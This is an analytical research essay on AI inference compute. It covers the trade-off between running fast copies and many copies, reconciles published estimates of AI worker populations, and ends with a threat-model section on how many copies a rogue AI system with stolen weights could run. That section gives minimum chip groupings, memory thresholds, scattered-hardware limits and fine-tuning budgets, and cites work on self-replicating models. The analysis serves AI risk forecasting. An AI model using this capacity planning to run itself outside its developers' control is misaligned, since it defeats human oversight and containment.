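The table below compares these trade-offs and includes the SemiAnalysis tests of DeepSeek-R1 from the first section. The number of copies falls by a factor equal to the speedup multiplied by the factor by which output drops.

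| Evidence | Each copy is faster by | Total output falls by | Copies fall by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, from 30 to 200 tokens per second | 6.7 | 3.7 | 25 |
| Cloudflare, from 32 copies to 8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Cloudflare, from 32 copies to 1 | 2.8 | 11 | 32 |
| Dean, from 45 to 1,350 tokens per second | 30 | 15 | 440 |
| Fast mode for Opus 4.6, if price tracks compute | 2.5 | 6 | 15 |
| Fast mode for Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, if price tracks compute | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |

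How much total output an operator loses by running faster copies depends mostly on the starting point. SemiAnalysis began at 30 tokens a second with large batches, so speed could rise a lot before delays became the main limit. Cloudflare's chips had less room to speed up, and the last steps towards a single copy greatly reduced total output.

### What speed buys

Speed matters most for long chains of dependent steps, which copies can't divide among themselves. Suppose a project needs a chain of 10 million tokens. A copy writing 45 tokens a second takes about two and a half days to finish it, and a copy writing 1,350 takes about two hours. Running 440,000 of the slower copies wouldn't finish the chain any sooner.

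Faster thinking also shortens reaction time. At its highest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 takes almost four minutes to begin an answer, enough time for about 24,000 tokens of reasoning at 103 tokens a second. At 750 tokens a second, the same reasoning would take about 32 seconds. OpenAI's engineers use the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol during outages to read logs and look for the cause. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) suggests it for security teams facing a live cyberattack, where extra copies can't make up for a late response.

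Fewer copies are also easier to coordinate. If each of 1,000 copies writes a 500-token progress report, the reports total 500,000 tokens, and one copy of Fable 5.2 can hold them all in its million-token context. Reports from 440,000 copies would total 220 million tokens. The operator would need hundreds of copies to read them and more to combine the summaries, and some detail would be lost at each level.

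Speed helps only with the part of a job that consists of thinking. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about adding processors to a computer, and his rule applies here too:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If a job is 80% thinking and 20% waiting for things like a program to compile or a person to reply, a thinker 50 times as fast finishes the job 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 50), or about 4.6, times as fast. Even an infinitely fast thinker would finish it only five times as fast.

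Er reports that Cerebras ran GDPval, a set of office tasks such as financial models and legal briefs, with GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed and on its own chips. The tasks finished 5.6 times faster on the Cerebras chips, although OpenAI says they generate tokens up to 14 times faster. If the full 14 times applied, about 11% of the original time went to parts of the tasks that didn't speed up. Cerebras sells the chips and ran the test itself, but it had no reason to understate the gain.

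Amdahl's law limits extra copies in the same way. If a single copy has to do 10% of a job step by step, 1,000 copies finish the job only 9.9 times faster than one. An operator can reduce some of the waiting by running tests on faster machines or by starting the next experiment before the last one has finished. A chain of dependent reasoning is harder to shorten this way, because a copy that starts on a later step has to guess the results of the earlier ones.

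### The penalty for parallel work

Even when a job can be split into parts, the thousandth worker usually adds less than the first. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's experiments, and the best ideas get used first. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect. In a 1995 model of economic growth, Charles Jones represented it by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. With a λ of 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress.

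Thinking faster doesn't have this penalty. A team that thinks ten times as fast can do ten years of work in one, as long as its experiments keep up. So for N copies, each thinking S times as fast as a person, the rate of progress is proportional to S × N^λ, whereas the number of human-equivalent workers is N × S.

Dean's fast setup runs 30 times faster than the slow one but has 440 times fewer copies, so it makes more progress when 30 is greater than 440^λ, or when λ is below about 0.56. At a λ of 0.5, the fast setup makes about 1.4 times as much progress, even though it writes 15 times fewer tokens. At a λ of 0.75, the slow setup makes about three times as much. If price tracks compute, the break-even λ is 0.34 for the original Opus 4.6 fast mode and 0.57 for the fast modes at twice the standard price.

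Waiting makes speed less attractive. If the slow copies spend 20% of their time waiting for the outside world, the fast ones finish only 4.4 times sooner instead of 30 times, and the break-even λ drops to 0.24. If the chips can serve other copies during the waits, the break-even λ is about 0.36.

Nobody has a reliable value of λ for AI workers. It could be lower than for people, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and fail on the same tasks. In METR's contest to train a small model, for example, a second agent mostly repeated the first one's search. But copies need no recruiting or training and can share notes instantly, which would raise λ. λ also varies by task. It should be close to 1 for checking a million files for known flaws, and much lower for finding one new idea.

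In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland used a thought experiment to examine the value of speed. They imagined an AI company whose staff have one week to do research instead of a year. The company has a fifth as many researchers as a normal one, but enough chips to use the same total compute in its week as the normal company uses in its year.

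Most people would expect the slow company to make much less progress. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who does should also expect much more progress from a company whose AI researchers outnumber today's staff and think 50 times as fast as people, even with no extra compute for experiments. Someone who expects little gain from the fast company has to explain why losing researchers' time hurts so much more than adding it helps.

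One possible explanation is that companies already balance staff against chips, so taking away most of the researchers' time leaves chips with nothing useful to run, while adding more leaves researchers waiting for chips. The slow company's week might also be too short for experiments that have to run one after another. Thinking faster doesn't solve this, because the experiments take as long as before. Both points suggest that the gain from a 50-fold speed-up would be smaller than the loss from a 50-fold slowdown. The gain could still be large, depending on how much a researcher with 50 times as long to think could learn from each experiment.

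## Why published estimates of the AI population differ so widely

How much a company could gain from AI researchers depends on how many it can run, and published estimates of that number range from a few thousand to 3 trillion. Most of these estimates concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Counting AGIs* (Stewart Hunter and Taylor, 2024), an essay written for a course on AI governance, defines AGI as a system that can independently do virtually anything a human professional can do. It reviews three earlier estimates and adds five estimation methods.

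All the estimates divide the available compute by the compute one worker needs. Forecasters disagree about both numbers and about what counts as a worker.

### Reusing the training cluster

Nobody knows how many chips a company will have when it first builds AGI, so most forecasters start from the training run. A company that has just trained a model still has the chips and can use them to run copies. Dividing the operations in the training run by its length in seconds gives the average number of operations those chips performed per second.

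Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, applied this shortcut to GPT-4 in 2023. *Counting AGIs* sets out his steps:

- Training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second.
- GPT-4 had about 500 billion weights, so each token took about 10¹² operations, at two per weight.
- The training chips could therefore write 3 million tokens a second.
- At 10 tokens a second per copy, that makes 300,000 copies.

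Davidson worked out GPT-4's size from its training compute using Chinchilla scaling, a rule that says a developer gets the best model for a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with N weights needs 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. For 3 × 10²⁵ operations, N is 500 billion.

The same method gives much larger numbers for future systems. In a longer report that year, Davidson supposed that AGIs doing software research might get 10³⁶ operations in a year and that each would need 10¹⁶ a second, which is enough compute for 3 trillion of them. His September 2023 talk, *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, used a more modest example in which the training chips could do 40 million forward passes a second, each producing one token. He warned that early AGI might need a thousand passes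 to match one second of a researcher's work. That would leave the equivalent of 40,000 researchers, still far more than the hundreds of people then advancing the best models.

Holden Karnofsky had made a similar argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ operations to train and need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The training compute would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky concluded that whoever trained the system could use the same compute to "run several hundred million copies for about a year each".

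Karnofsky's result is an amount of work, so the number of copies depends on how quickly the chips do it. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra on the compute that human-level AI might need, but he set the compute needed to run each copy at a tenth of her central estimate. He wanted to show that AI systems no smarter than people could be dangerous because of their numbers. Several hundred million copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expected them to earn money and rent more chips.

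Two widely quoted estimates from 2024 concern the years around 2027. Aschenbrenner wrote that once AGI exists, companies could probably run many millions of copies, "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents", and soon afterwards run them at ten or more times human speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the chips used to train a powerful AI system could run millions of instances of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He repeated that estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), with the caveat that slow software or the physical world might hold the instances back. Fortune (2026) reports that he compares such a system to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

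Amodei based his speed range on the models of 2024, which he said could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. A person needs about two minutes to read a 500-word page and ten to type it, so those models were roughly 60 times faster at reading and 30 times faster at writing. But writing a page in 20 seconds is only about four times the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at 380 words a minute.

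*Counting AGIs* raises Aschenbrenner's estimate of 100 million human-equivalents to "billions" to account for their tenfold speed. If his estimate already includes speed, this adjustment counts speed twice. Elsewhere in *Counting AGIs*, Stewart Hunter and Taylor avoid multiplying by speed for this reason.

The training-cluster shortcut undercounts when a company has many more chips than it used for its last training run. Stewart Hunter and Taylor point out that if training took only 10% of a company's compute, the company could run ten times as many copies. They keep the shortcut partly because Epoch AI found that an even split between training and inference is roughly optimal, and partly because they expect competitors and security rules to stop a developer from getting many more chips. A commenter on their essay disagreed, arguing that a company whose AGI can do any remote job earns so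 much from each chip that it can outbid every other customer for rented compute.

New models don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI getting more from improving post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text. Inferring OpenAI's capacity from the training compute of these two models would suggest that it shrank in 2025, when its fleet grew 4.5-fold.

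### Whether larger models cost more per token

Forecasters generally expect the first AGI to take far more compute to train than GPT-4 did. The bigger training cluster can then run more copies, but only if the cost of each token rises more slowly than the size of the cluster. The table shows what happens to Davidson's 300,000 copies if training compute grows 10,000-fold over a training run of the same length:

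| Assumption about the cost of a token | Cost per token | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to training compute | 10,000 times higher | 300,000 |
| Rises with the square root of training compute | 100 times higher | 30 million |
| Stays flat | Unchanged | 3 billion |

Davidson assumed that compute per token grows as the square root of training compute, which follows from Chinchilla scaling. He supposed that GPT-5 would have ten times the weights of GPT-4 and ten times the training data. It would then take 100 times the compute to train and use ten times as much compute per token, so OpenAI could run 3 million copies. Repeating this step gives 30 million copies of GPT-6. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses the same rule, under which a model three times as large takes about ten times the training compute.

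Aschenbrenner assumed that the number of operations per token would stay flat because he expected better algorithms to offset the increase from larger models. His evidence was that GPT-4 cost less to use in 2024 than GPT-3 did at its release. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor calculate the population under two extreme assumptions about the compute needed per token. If compute per token keeps the same ratio to training compute as it had for GPT-3, a company could run about 7,800 AGIs however much compute it had used for training. If compute per token stays constant, the company could run 6.1 billion in 2030. Both figures assume that each AGI generates 13.3 tokens a second.

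The flat-cost figure is about 780,000 times the fixed-ratio figure. A factor of 9,000 comes from the assumption about cost, because Stewart Hunter and Taylor expect the largest training run of 2030 to be 9,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The remaining factor of nearly 90 comes from the starting points. The flat-cost method starts from an estimate that OpenAI's models were already writing 9 million tokens a second in 2024, while the fixed-ratio method uses the training and running costs of GPT-3, a much older model. Stewart Hunter and Taylor consider the fixed-ratio method the hardest of their methods to justify.

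Two more of their methods don't use past models to predict the compute needed per token. One assumes that each AGI runs on 10¹⁵ operations a second, which Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a human brain. The estimated population is then 28,000 in 2025, 22 million in 2030 and 139 million in 2035.

The other calculation starts from an estimate that an H100 can write 256 tokens a second with GPT-4, which implies 2.56 with a model 100 times as large. Epoch AI projected that a leading company might have 102 million H100e in 2030, enough for 261 million tokens a second with the larger model. That gives 20 million to 225 million AI workers, depending on the human word rate used, or up to 750 million if memory limits slow the chips less.

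The essay's fifth method adjusts the others for models that need more tokens than a person to do the same work. With ten times as many tokens, the flat-cost population for 2030 falls to 611 million, and with 100,000 times as many, the fixed-ratio population falls to a single AGI. The essay's formula for this adjustment mistakenly divides by capability per token, so a less capable model would produce more workers, but the tables correctly multiply.

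Stewart Hunter and Taylor also average all the populations from their first four methods, which gives 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. Multiplying by 24 to account for round-the-clock work, several competing projects and the switch of training chips to inference raises these to 67 billion and 1.5 billion. The average mixes years from 2025 to 2035 and assumptions that can't all be true, so it isn't an estimate for any particular date. They advise readers to use the numbers for the year that interests them.

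### What happened to costs

Evidence since 2024 suggests that the compute needed per token is flat or falling. Davidson's assumptions imply that GPT-5 would need about 10¹³ operations per token. Epoch AI's estimate is 17 to 100 times lower because it guesses that GPT-5 has at most 300 billion active weights, while Davidson's rule gives 5 trillion. Many newer models hold far more weights than they use for any one token, so a model's size is no longer a reliable guide to the number of operations per token.

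Prices vary in a similar way, although they include profit. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in 2025, and Anthropic charged $25 for Opus 5 in 2026. By Milkweed's rough estimate, the price of GPT-4-style output fell from about $40 per million tokens to $0.10 in less than two years.

The fall in GPT-4's price is for a fixed level of ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year (quoted in Willison, 2025). These declines show how many more copies of last year's model the same chips can run, but not how many copies of the newest model they can run, which is what matters for the first AGI.

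But the cost per worker can rise even when the cost per token stays flat. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, an hour of human thought is 6,000 tokens, and GPT-5 used 17 to 170 times as many on software work that takes a person an hour. Models improved partly by reasoning at greater length, which raises the cost of every task. Stewart Hunter and Taylor noted in 2024 that methods that use extra inference to gain ability would bring AGI sooner but make its first population smaller.

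### Two counts for the whole world

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* estimates that the world's chips can support 6.8 million "digital employees". The estimate assumes a world stock equal to 6 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, 60% of which run models. A server with eight chips generates 3,000 tokens a second at its peak and averages 1,500 at 50% utilisation, enough for 15 employees at 100 tokens a second each.

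The post tests this result in two ways. AI providers earn about $90 billion a year. At the prices of leading models, that would pay for 5 to 11 million AI employees, each using 57.6 million tokens a month. The roughly 10 gigawatts of power available for running language models would support 15.4 million such employees.

The chip count and the revenue count are further apart than they seem. The 57.6 million tokens are for a 160-hour month, but the chips can run for all 730 hours. If each employee works only 160 of those hours, the same chips could support about 31 million employees, several times the number the revenue pays for.

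Milkweed starts from the cost of work that AI agents had already done. In METR's tests, $80 of model use replaced about 13 hours of human labour, which works out to roughly $6 per hour of labour replaced. That was half the price of renting an H100 from Amazon for an hour, so one H100 could do the work of two people. Milkweed multiplies those two workers per H100 by a world stock of about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and gets 8 million workers, less than 1% of the world's billion knowledge workers.

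The result depends heavily on the rental price. At $2 an hour, the price Erdil used for an H100, $6 would rent one for three hours, so an H100 would do the work of only a third of a person. Using the price of model use also overstates what the AI costs to run, because that price includes the seller's profit.

These two world totals happen to be close to Epoch AI's 7 million, but Epoch AI counted only the workers that OpenAI could run on 480,000 H100e.

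### Workers per H100e

Dividing each estimate by its compute puts them on one scale. The table shows how many people working at the same moment would match one H100e, and how many employees working eight hours a day would match one running around the clock. For estimates given in operations, one H100e counts as 10¹⁵ operations a second, about an H100's peak on the 16-bit numbers common in training. An H100 can do about twice that on 8-bit numbers, and using that rate would double the figures for Davidson, Karnofsky and the brain.

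| Estimate | Tokens per second per H100e | Tokens per second per worker | Workers at one moment | Eight-hour workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| *Counting AGIs*, GPT-4 | 256 | 13.3 | 19 | 58 |
| AI 2027, early 2027 | 170 | 10 | 17 | 52 |
| Karnofsky, human-level AI | – | – | 10 | 30 |
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 | 460 | 94 | 5 | 15 |
| Milkweed, AI of 2025 | – | – | 2 | 6 |
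| *How Many Digital Employees*, inference chips only | 190 | 100 | 2 | 6 |
| *Counting AGIs*, brain | – | – | 1 | 3 |
| *Counting AGIs*, 2030 model | 2.6 | 13.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Epoch AI estimates 15 workers per H100e and AI 2027 estimates 17, but they define a worker differently. Epoch AI counts people who work eight hours a day, while AI 2027 counts workers active at one moment. Under either definition, the two estimates differ by a factor of about 3.5, so the similar figures do not confirm each other.

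The two estimates are similar because their differences nearly cancel. Epoch AI's chips write 2.7 times as many tokens as those in the other estimate, but its workers use 9.4 times as many, because it defines a worker mostly by software tasks instead of the speed of thought. Epoch AI also counts eight-hour workers, which triples its total. Multiplying 2.7 by 3 and dividing by 9.4 gives 0.86, which is close to 1 by coincidence. The figure of 17 uses a round rate of 10 tokens a second per person. At Dean's own rate of 10 words a second, it would be 13.

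Estimates of the chips' output differ for reasons that also partly cancel. Dean's model needs about 20 trillion operations per token, 33 to 200 times as many as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. He offsets much of this by assuming the chips run at about 86% of their peak rate on 4-bit numbers, whereas Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% of the 8-bit peak. Dean's specialised chip is equivalent to twice as many H100s by memory bandwidth as by calculating rate, and using bandwidth would lower the 17 to about 9.

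Davidson's figure of 100 workers per H100e is high because it treats the training chips as 3,000 H100s running at peak performance. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 older chips, together equal to about 7,000 H100s. They averaged about 40% of their peak, which Davidson's method already takes into account. Dividing his 300,000 copies by 7,000 gives about 40 workers per H100e.

Even 40% utilization is high for inference, where chips often wait for memory. The estimate of 256 tokens a second for GPT-4 on an H100 allows for this and is about a quarter of the 1,000 that Davidson's inputs imply. If one worker is counted as 94 tokens a second, as Epoch AI does, Davidson's 1,000 tokens a second would support about 11 workers per chip at a time, not 100.

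### How the forecasts compare with real fleets

Davidson forecast 3 million copies of GPT-5, each running at 10 tokens a second. By that measure his forecast was too low, since Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025 is about 220 million a second, enough for 22 million copies. He was about right on chips, since his assumptions imply a training cluster equal to 300,000 H100s and OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 for inference. The error came mainly from expecting a much larger model. By Epoch AI's unit, however, the same tokens matched about 2.3 million people working at one moment, which is close to his forecast. The two figures are close because GPT-5 used less compute per token than he expected but needed more tokens to match a worker's output.

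Of the methods in *Counting AGIs*, the flat-cost one was the most accurate for 2025. It gave 7.8 million workers at 13.3 tokens a second each, compared with 16.5 million at the same speed from Epoch AI's token count. The fixed-ratio method gave at most about 520,000 at that speed, using its most favourable figures for GPT-4. The training-cluster shortcut implied that the leading company would have the equivalent of only 28,000 H100s running at full speed in 2025, about a seventeenth of OpenAI's inference fleet.

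Whether Aschenbrenner's 100 million human-equivalents have arrived depends on how many tokens count as one human-equivalent. At his rate of 100 tokens a minute, they would need 167 million tokens a second, which OpenAI had already passed in autumn 2025. At Epoch AI's rate of 94 tokens a second, they would need 9.4 billion tokens a second, or about 20 million H100e running models like GPT-5. The whole world had only about 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, if buyers took one quarter to install new chips. Epoch AI expected the stock to double or triple in 2026, which would bring it to between 32 and 48 million.

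Amodei's speed range has held up well. Claude Fable 5.2 writes about 12 times as fast as Epoch AI's human thinker, and the fastest version of GPT-5.6 Sol reaches about 90 times. His estimate of the number of instances is harder to test. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. At $1.30 to $2.10 per H100e-hour, Anthropic could rent 2.2 to 3.5 million H100e with that money. If it used them all for inference, at 15 eight-hour workers per H100e, it would have 30 to 50 million workers, about the population of Amodei's imagined country.

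But these workers could do only the tasks that current models can do, while Amodei described something smarter than any Nobel Prize winner. He also counted only the chips that trained the model, whereas Anthropic's spending covers its whole fleet.

Milkweed forecast that the world would have enough compute to match 10% of its knowledge workers (100 million people) in 2026 and all of them in 2027, provided inference costs kept falling at least tenfold a year. If 32 to 48 million H100e are running by the end of 2026, the original rate of two workers per H100e gives 64 to 96 million workers, so growth in chips alone would nearly meet the first forecast. Meeting the second would also require a large fall in the cost of work, because nobody expects the stock of chips to grow tenfold in a year.

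Some inputs can be checked before the forecast date. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes less than half as many chips as Epoch AI estimates were running at the end of 2025. Training Karnofsky's system would take 32 million H100s running at peak speed for a full year. That number of chips is roughly the low end of the stock that Epoch AI's growth rates imply for the end of 2026. His assumption that running the system takes 10¹⁴ operations a second looks more realistic, since a worker running on GPT-5 at 94 tokens a second needs between 10¹³ and 6 × 10¹³.

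### Checks to apply to a new estimate

A reader can test a new estimate of the AI population by rebuilding it from its inputs:

- Find out which chips it counts. A training cluster, a company's inference fleet, its total fleet and the world's stock can differ from one another by a factor of ten or more.
- Divide the total tokens per second by the number of H100e. The Kimi K2.6 estimates for Nvidia's Blackwell chips run from 58 for long agent sessions to 2,300 for short requests. A figure near the top of that range is doubtful for agents, and so is one that assumes chips run at their peak rate.
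- Find the number of tokens per worker and whether it comes from typing, thinking or measured tasks. Check too that the throughput and the rate per worker both count only written tokens, or both include the tokens the model reads.
- See whether the workers are people at one moment, employees on eight-hour shifts or years of work by one copy.
- If the estimate also gives a speed multiple, check whether the number of workers already includes it.
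- For a future model, look for two separate assumptions, one about the cost of a token and one about how many tokens a task takes. Forecasters in 2024 argued mostly about the cost of a token, and the number of tokens per task then rose by far more than they expected.
- Before treating two similar estimates as confirmation of each other, convert both to tokens per H100e and tokens per worker. If those differ, the totals agree by chance. If they match, check that both estimates didn't take them from the same source.

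## What a rogue system with stolen weights can run

The training-cluster shortcut assumes that whoever runs a model also trained it. A rogue system with stolen weights skips the training, which for GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations by Davidson's figures. The same number of operations would generate about 30 trillion tokens with the finished model. All of OpenAI's models together generated an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025.

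Training also needs chips that work as one machine. After each batch of text, the chips combine their corrections to the weights, and every chip waits for the combined result before starting the next batch. Tens of thousands of chips have to keep this up for months over very fast links. Inference has no such step, so two groups of chips running the same model only have to exchange the messages their copies send each other about their work. Each group needs only enough memory for one set of weights and its copies' KV caches.

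### The smallest group that works

The number of copies that a linked group of chips can hold is:

copies = (chips × memory per chip − bytes of weights) ÷ cache per copy

If the weights take up more memory than the group has, the result is negative and the group can't run the model at normal speed. Dean's hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters has 5 terabytes of weights. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, so 26 of them fall 8 gigabytes short. A 27th chip leaves 184 gigabytes after the weights are loaded, enough for seven copies with Dean's caches of 25 gigabytes each.

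Models with published sizes need fewer chips. The table lists the fewest chips that can hold each model at half a byte per parameter and leave some room for caches.

| Model | Parameters | Weights | B200s (192 GB) | H100s (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 3 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 5 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 8 | 19 |
| Dean's hypothetical model | 10 trillion | 5,000 GB | 27 | 63 |

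Even the last row is only about 65 H100e, less than a thousandth of 1% of the chips running at the end of 2025. Any compute share large enough to appear in a forecast is far above the threshold in total, but the threshold still matters because it applies to each linked group separately.

Real systems need somewhat more memory than the formula implies. *The qs Inequality* (2026) sets aside memory for other software and a safety margin before it counts copies. A 10% margin would raise the minimum for Dean's model from 27 chips to 29. The paper also compares ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2.6, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. With long texts, the mixture-of-experts models leave less room for caches and so run fewer copies at once. They do less arithmetic but need more memory, and a small group of chips runs out of memory before it runs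 out of arithmetic capacity.

### Copies come in blocks

Once the weights fit, each extra B200 in the group has room for seven or eight more copies of Dean's model. A B200 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory at its rated speed, so when its memory is full, each copy writes about 42 tokens a second, whatever the size of the group.

| B200s in one group | Memory left for caches | Copies | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per chip |
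|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 27 | 184 GB | 7 | 290 | 11 |
| 36 | 1,912 GB | 76 | 3,200 | 88 |
| 54 | 5,368 GB | 214 | 8,900 | 165 |
| 72 (one rack) | 8,824 GB | 352 | 14,700 | 204 |

A full rack gets about 19 times as much output from each chip as the smallest working group does. The arithmetic units are busy about 2% of the time with seven copies and about 40% with 352 copies, assuming the model uses all its weights for every token.

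The way the chips are grouped can matter more than their number. A hundred B200s can hold 367 copies of Dean's model if they form one group of 72 and one of 28, but none if they form four groups of 25. Kimi K2.6 is much less sensitive to grouping. With 128,000 tokens of text per copy, the groups of 72 and 28 would hold about 4,000 copies, and twelve groups of eight with four chips left over would still hold about 2,800.

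Speeds in real use would be lower than the rated speeds. At the bandwidth and delays Epoch AI found in its Kimi tests, a rack running 352 copies of Dean's model would write about 4,200 tokens a second, or 12 per copy. If one worker equals 94 tokens a second, as Epoch AI's estimate implies for GPT-5, one rack would match 44 people working at the same time.

One percent of the chips running at the end of 2025, or 120,000 to 160,000 H100e, would fill 660 to 880 such racks. They could run 230,000 to 310,000 copies, which would do the work of 90,000 to 120,000 employees on eight-hour shifts. The same chips running a model like GPT-5 would do the work of about 2 million employees. A model as large as Dean's might need fewer tokens for each task, which would narrow the gap.

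### Scattered and older chips

Suppose the 72 chips of one rack are spread over ten buildings. Each building holds a tenth of the model's layers, and a message takes 20 milliseconds to reach the next building. Every token passes through all ten buildings, which adds 200 milliseconds. Without speculative decoding, each copy can then write at most five tokens a second, which is slower than Epoch AI's figure of about eight for human thought. The memory still holds only 352 copies, so total output is at most 1,760 tokens a second, about an eighth of the rack's rated output. Splitting each layer across the buildings would take 20 seconds per token, because Dean's model has 250 layers and each layer would need four exchanges.

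Scattered chips work better if each location can hold a whole model, because the locations then don't have to exchange data to generate each token. A single eight-chip machine can hold Kimi K2.6.

Older chips lose less speed than you might expect from their age, because an H100 can read its whole memory about as often per second as a B200 can. By Erdil's simplified formula, a single copy of Dean's model would write about 32 tokens a second on 27 B200s and 26 on 63 H100s. The H100s would draw about 90 kilowatts, compared with 56 for the B200s. The real gap in speed is probably wider, because H100s usually come eight to a machine, so 63 of them would need eight machines, and the links between machines are slower than the formula assumes.

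Some models can also run with less memory than the threshold. *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?* (2026) studies trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models that keep only part of their weights in main memory and read the rest from storage as needed. Keeping the most recently used weights in memory worked about 70% as well as a method that knew in advance which weights would be needed. With less memory, the system read more from storage and slowed down, but still ran.

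The slowdown can be large. Kimi K2.6 uses about 16 gigabytes of weights for each token. If a tenth of that came from a drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second, a lone copy would write about six tokens a second. *Trillion-Parameter MoE in a Box* (Xia, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a single machine that would keep the weights in a faster kind of flash memory. Two models, each on the trillion-parameter scale, met the target for completion time in the simulated machine, although the rest of its memory was far slower for its size than the kind on AI chips. The target included a 10% allowance. The machine was designed to run a small number of copies at a time, so hardware like this would lower the threshold but wouldn't support a large workforce.

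### Smaller models

Developers can make a small model more capable through distillation, which means training it on the output of a larger one. A distilled model might fit on a single chip, though making one takes some training compute.

Smaller models tend to be less capable. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. At half a byte per parameter they take up about 11 and 59 gigabytes, so either would fit on one H100. OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train the larger model, and it scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score five times as much as the smaller model's, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model's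 advantage tended to be greatest on the hardest tests.

Small models are getting better quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at the research centre MIT FutureTech estimate that the efficiency of inference at a given quality improves three- to tenfold a year. They base this on price, which depends mainly on how many weights a model uses for each token, whereas the memory threshold depends on all the weights. A mixture-of-experts design can therefore make a model much cheaper to run without reducing the memory it needs.

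*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that current large models are so big that their uncontrolled spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Small models are limited by their skill. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the separate steps of copying themselves but make mistakes when they attempt the whole sequence, and that they would probably spread slowly.

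### A model that stands still

Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* describes a developer that uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 10²⁶ to run it. With 10²⁶ more, the developer could double its output either by running twice as many copies or by training a more efficient model and running it on the original inference compute. A rogue system without training compute can only add copies.

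The rogue system's opponents keep releasing better models. If their efficiency improved three- to tenfold a year and the rogue system shared none of the gain, its output per chip would fall to between 32% and 58% of theirs after six months, and to between a tenth and a third after a year.

The rogue system would get some of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues separate methods that reduce the number of weights a model uses for each token, such as distillation and better designs, from methods that make each weight cheaper to run, such as speculative decoding. Methods that make weights cheaper to run also work on old weights, so a rogue system could adopt any that developers publish. Reducing the number of weights usually takes new training. Gundlach and colleagues found only a small fall in cost per weight among high-quality models, so the rogue system would probably miss most of the gain.

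Other estimates of progress are much higher. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Using a different average and leaving out one extreme case, he got a factor of 27. These figures include the effects of better hardware and price competition, so they overstate what a rogue system would lose by keeping the same model. They also leave out tasks that an old model can't do, no matter how many tokens it uses.

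A large rogue system would have some compute for training. If 1% of the world's chips formed one tightly linked cluster and ran at 40% of peak performance, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4, they could repeat GPT-4's training run in about a week. By the Chinchilla rule, the same cluster would take six to eight years to train a model with 10 trillion weights, all of them active. The chips would generate no tokens for the rogue system while they trained.

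### Fine-tuning and longer thinking

Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that adapts a finished model to particular work, can partly substitute for a new model. A proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would ban rounds of this later training above 10²³ operations, about 1/300 of the total used to train GPT-4. A single B200 rack running at 40% of its peak would need about 16 days to do 10²³ operations.

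Training a model further can bring large gains. Ruiloba Portilla reports that on some tests, teaching models to reason at length was worth up to ten times the original training compute. But a model stolen in late 2026 would already have that gain, and nobody has shown that small rounds of fine-tuning can keep an old model level with newer ones.

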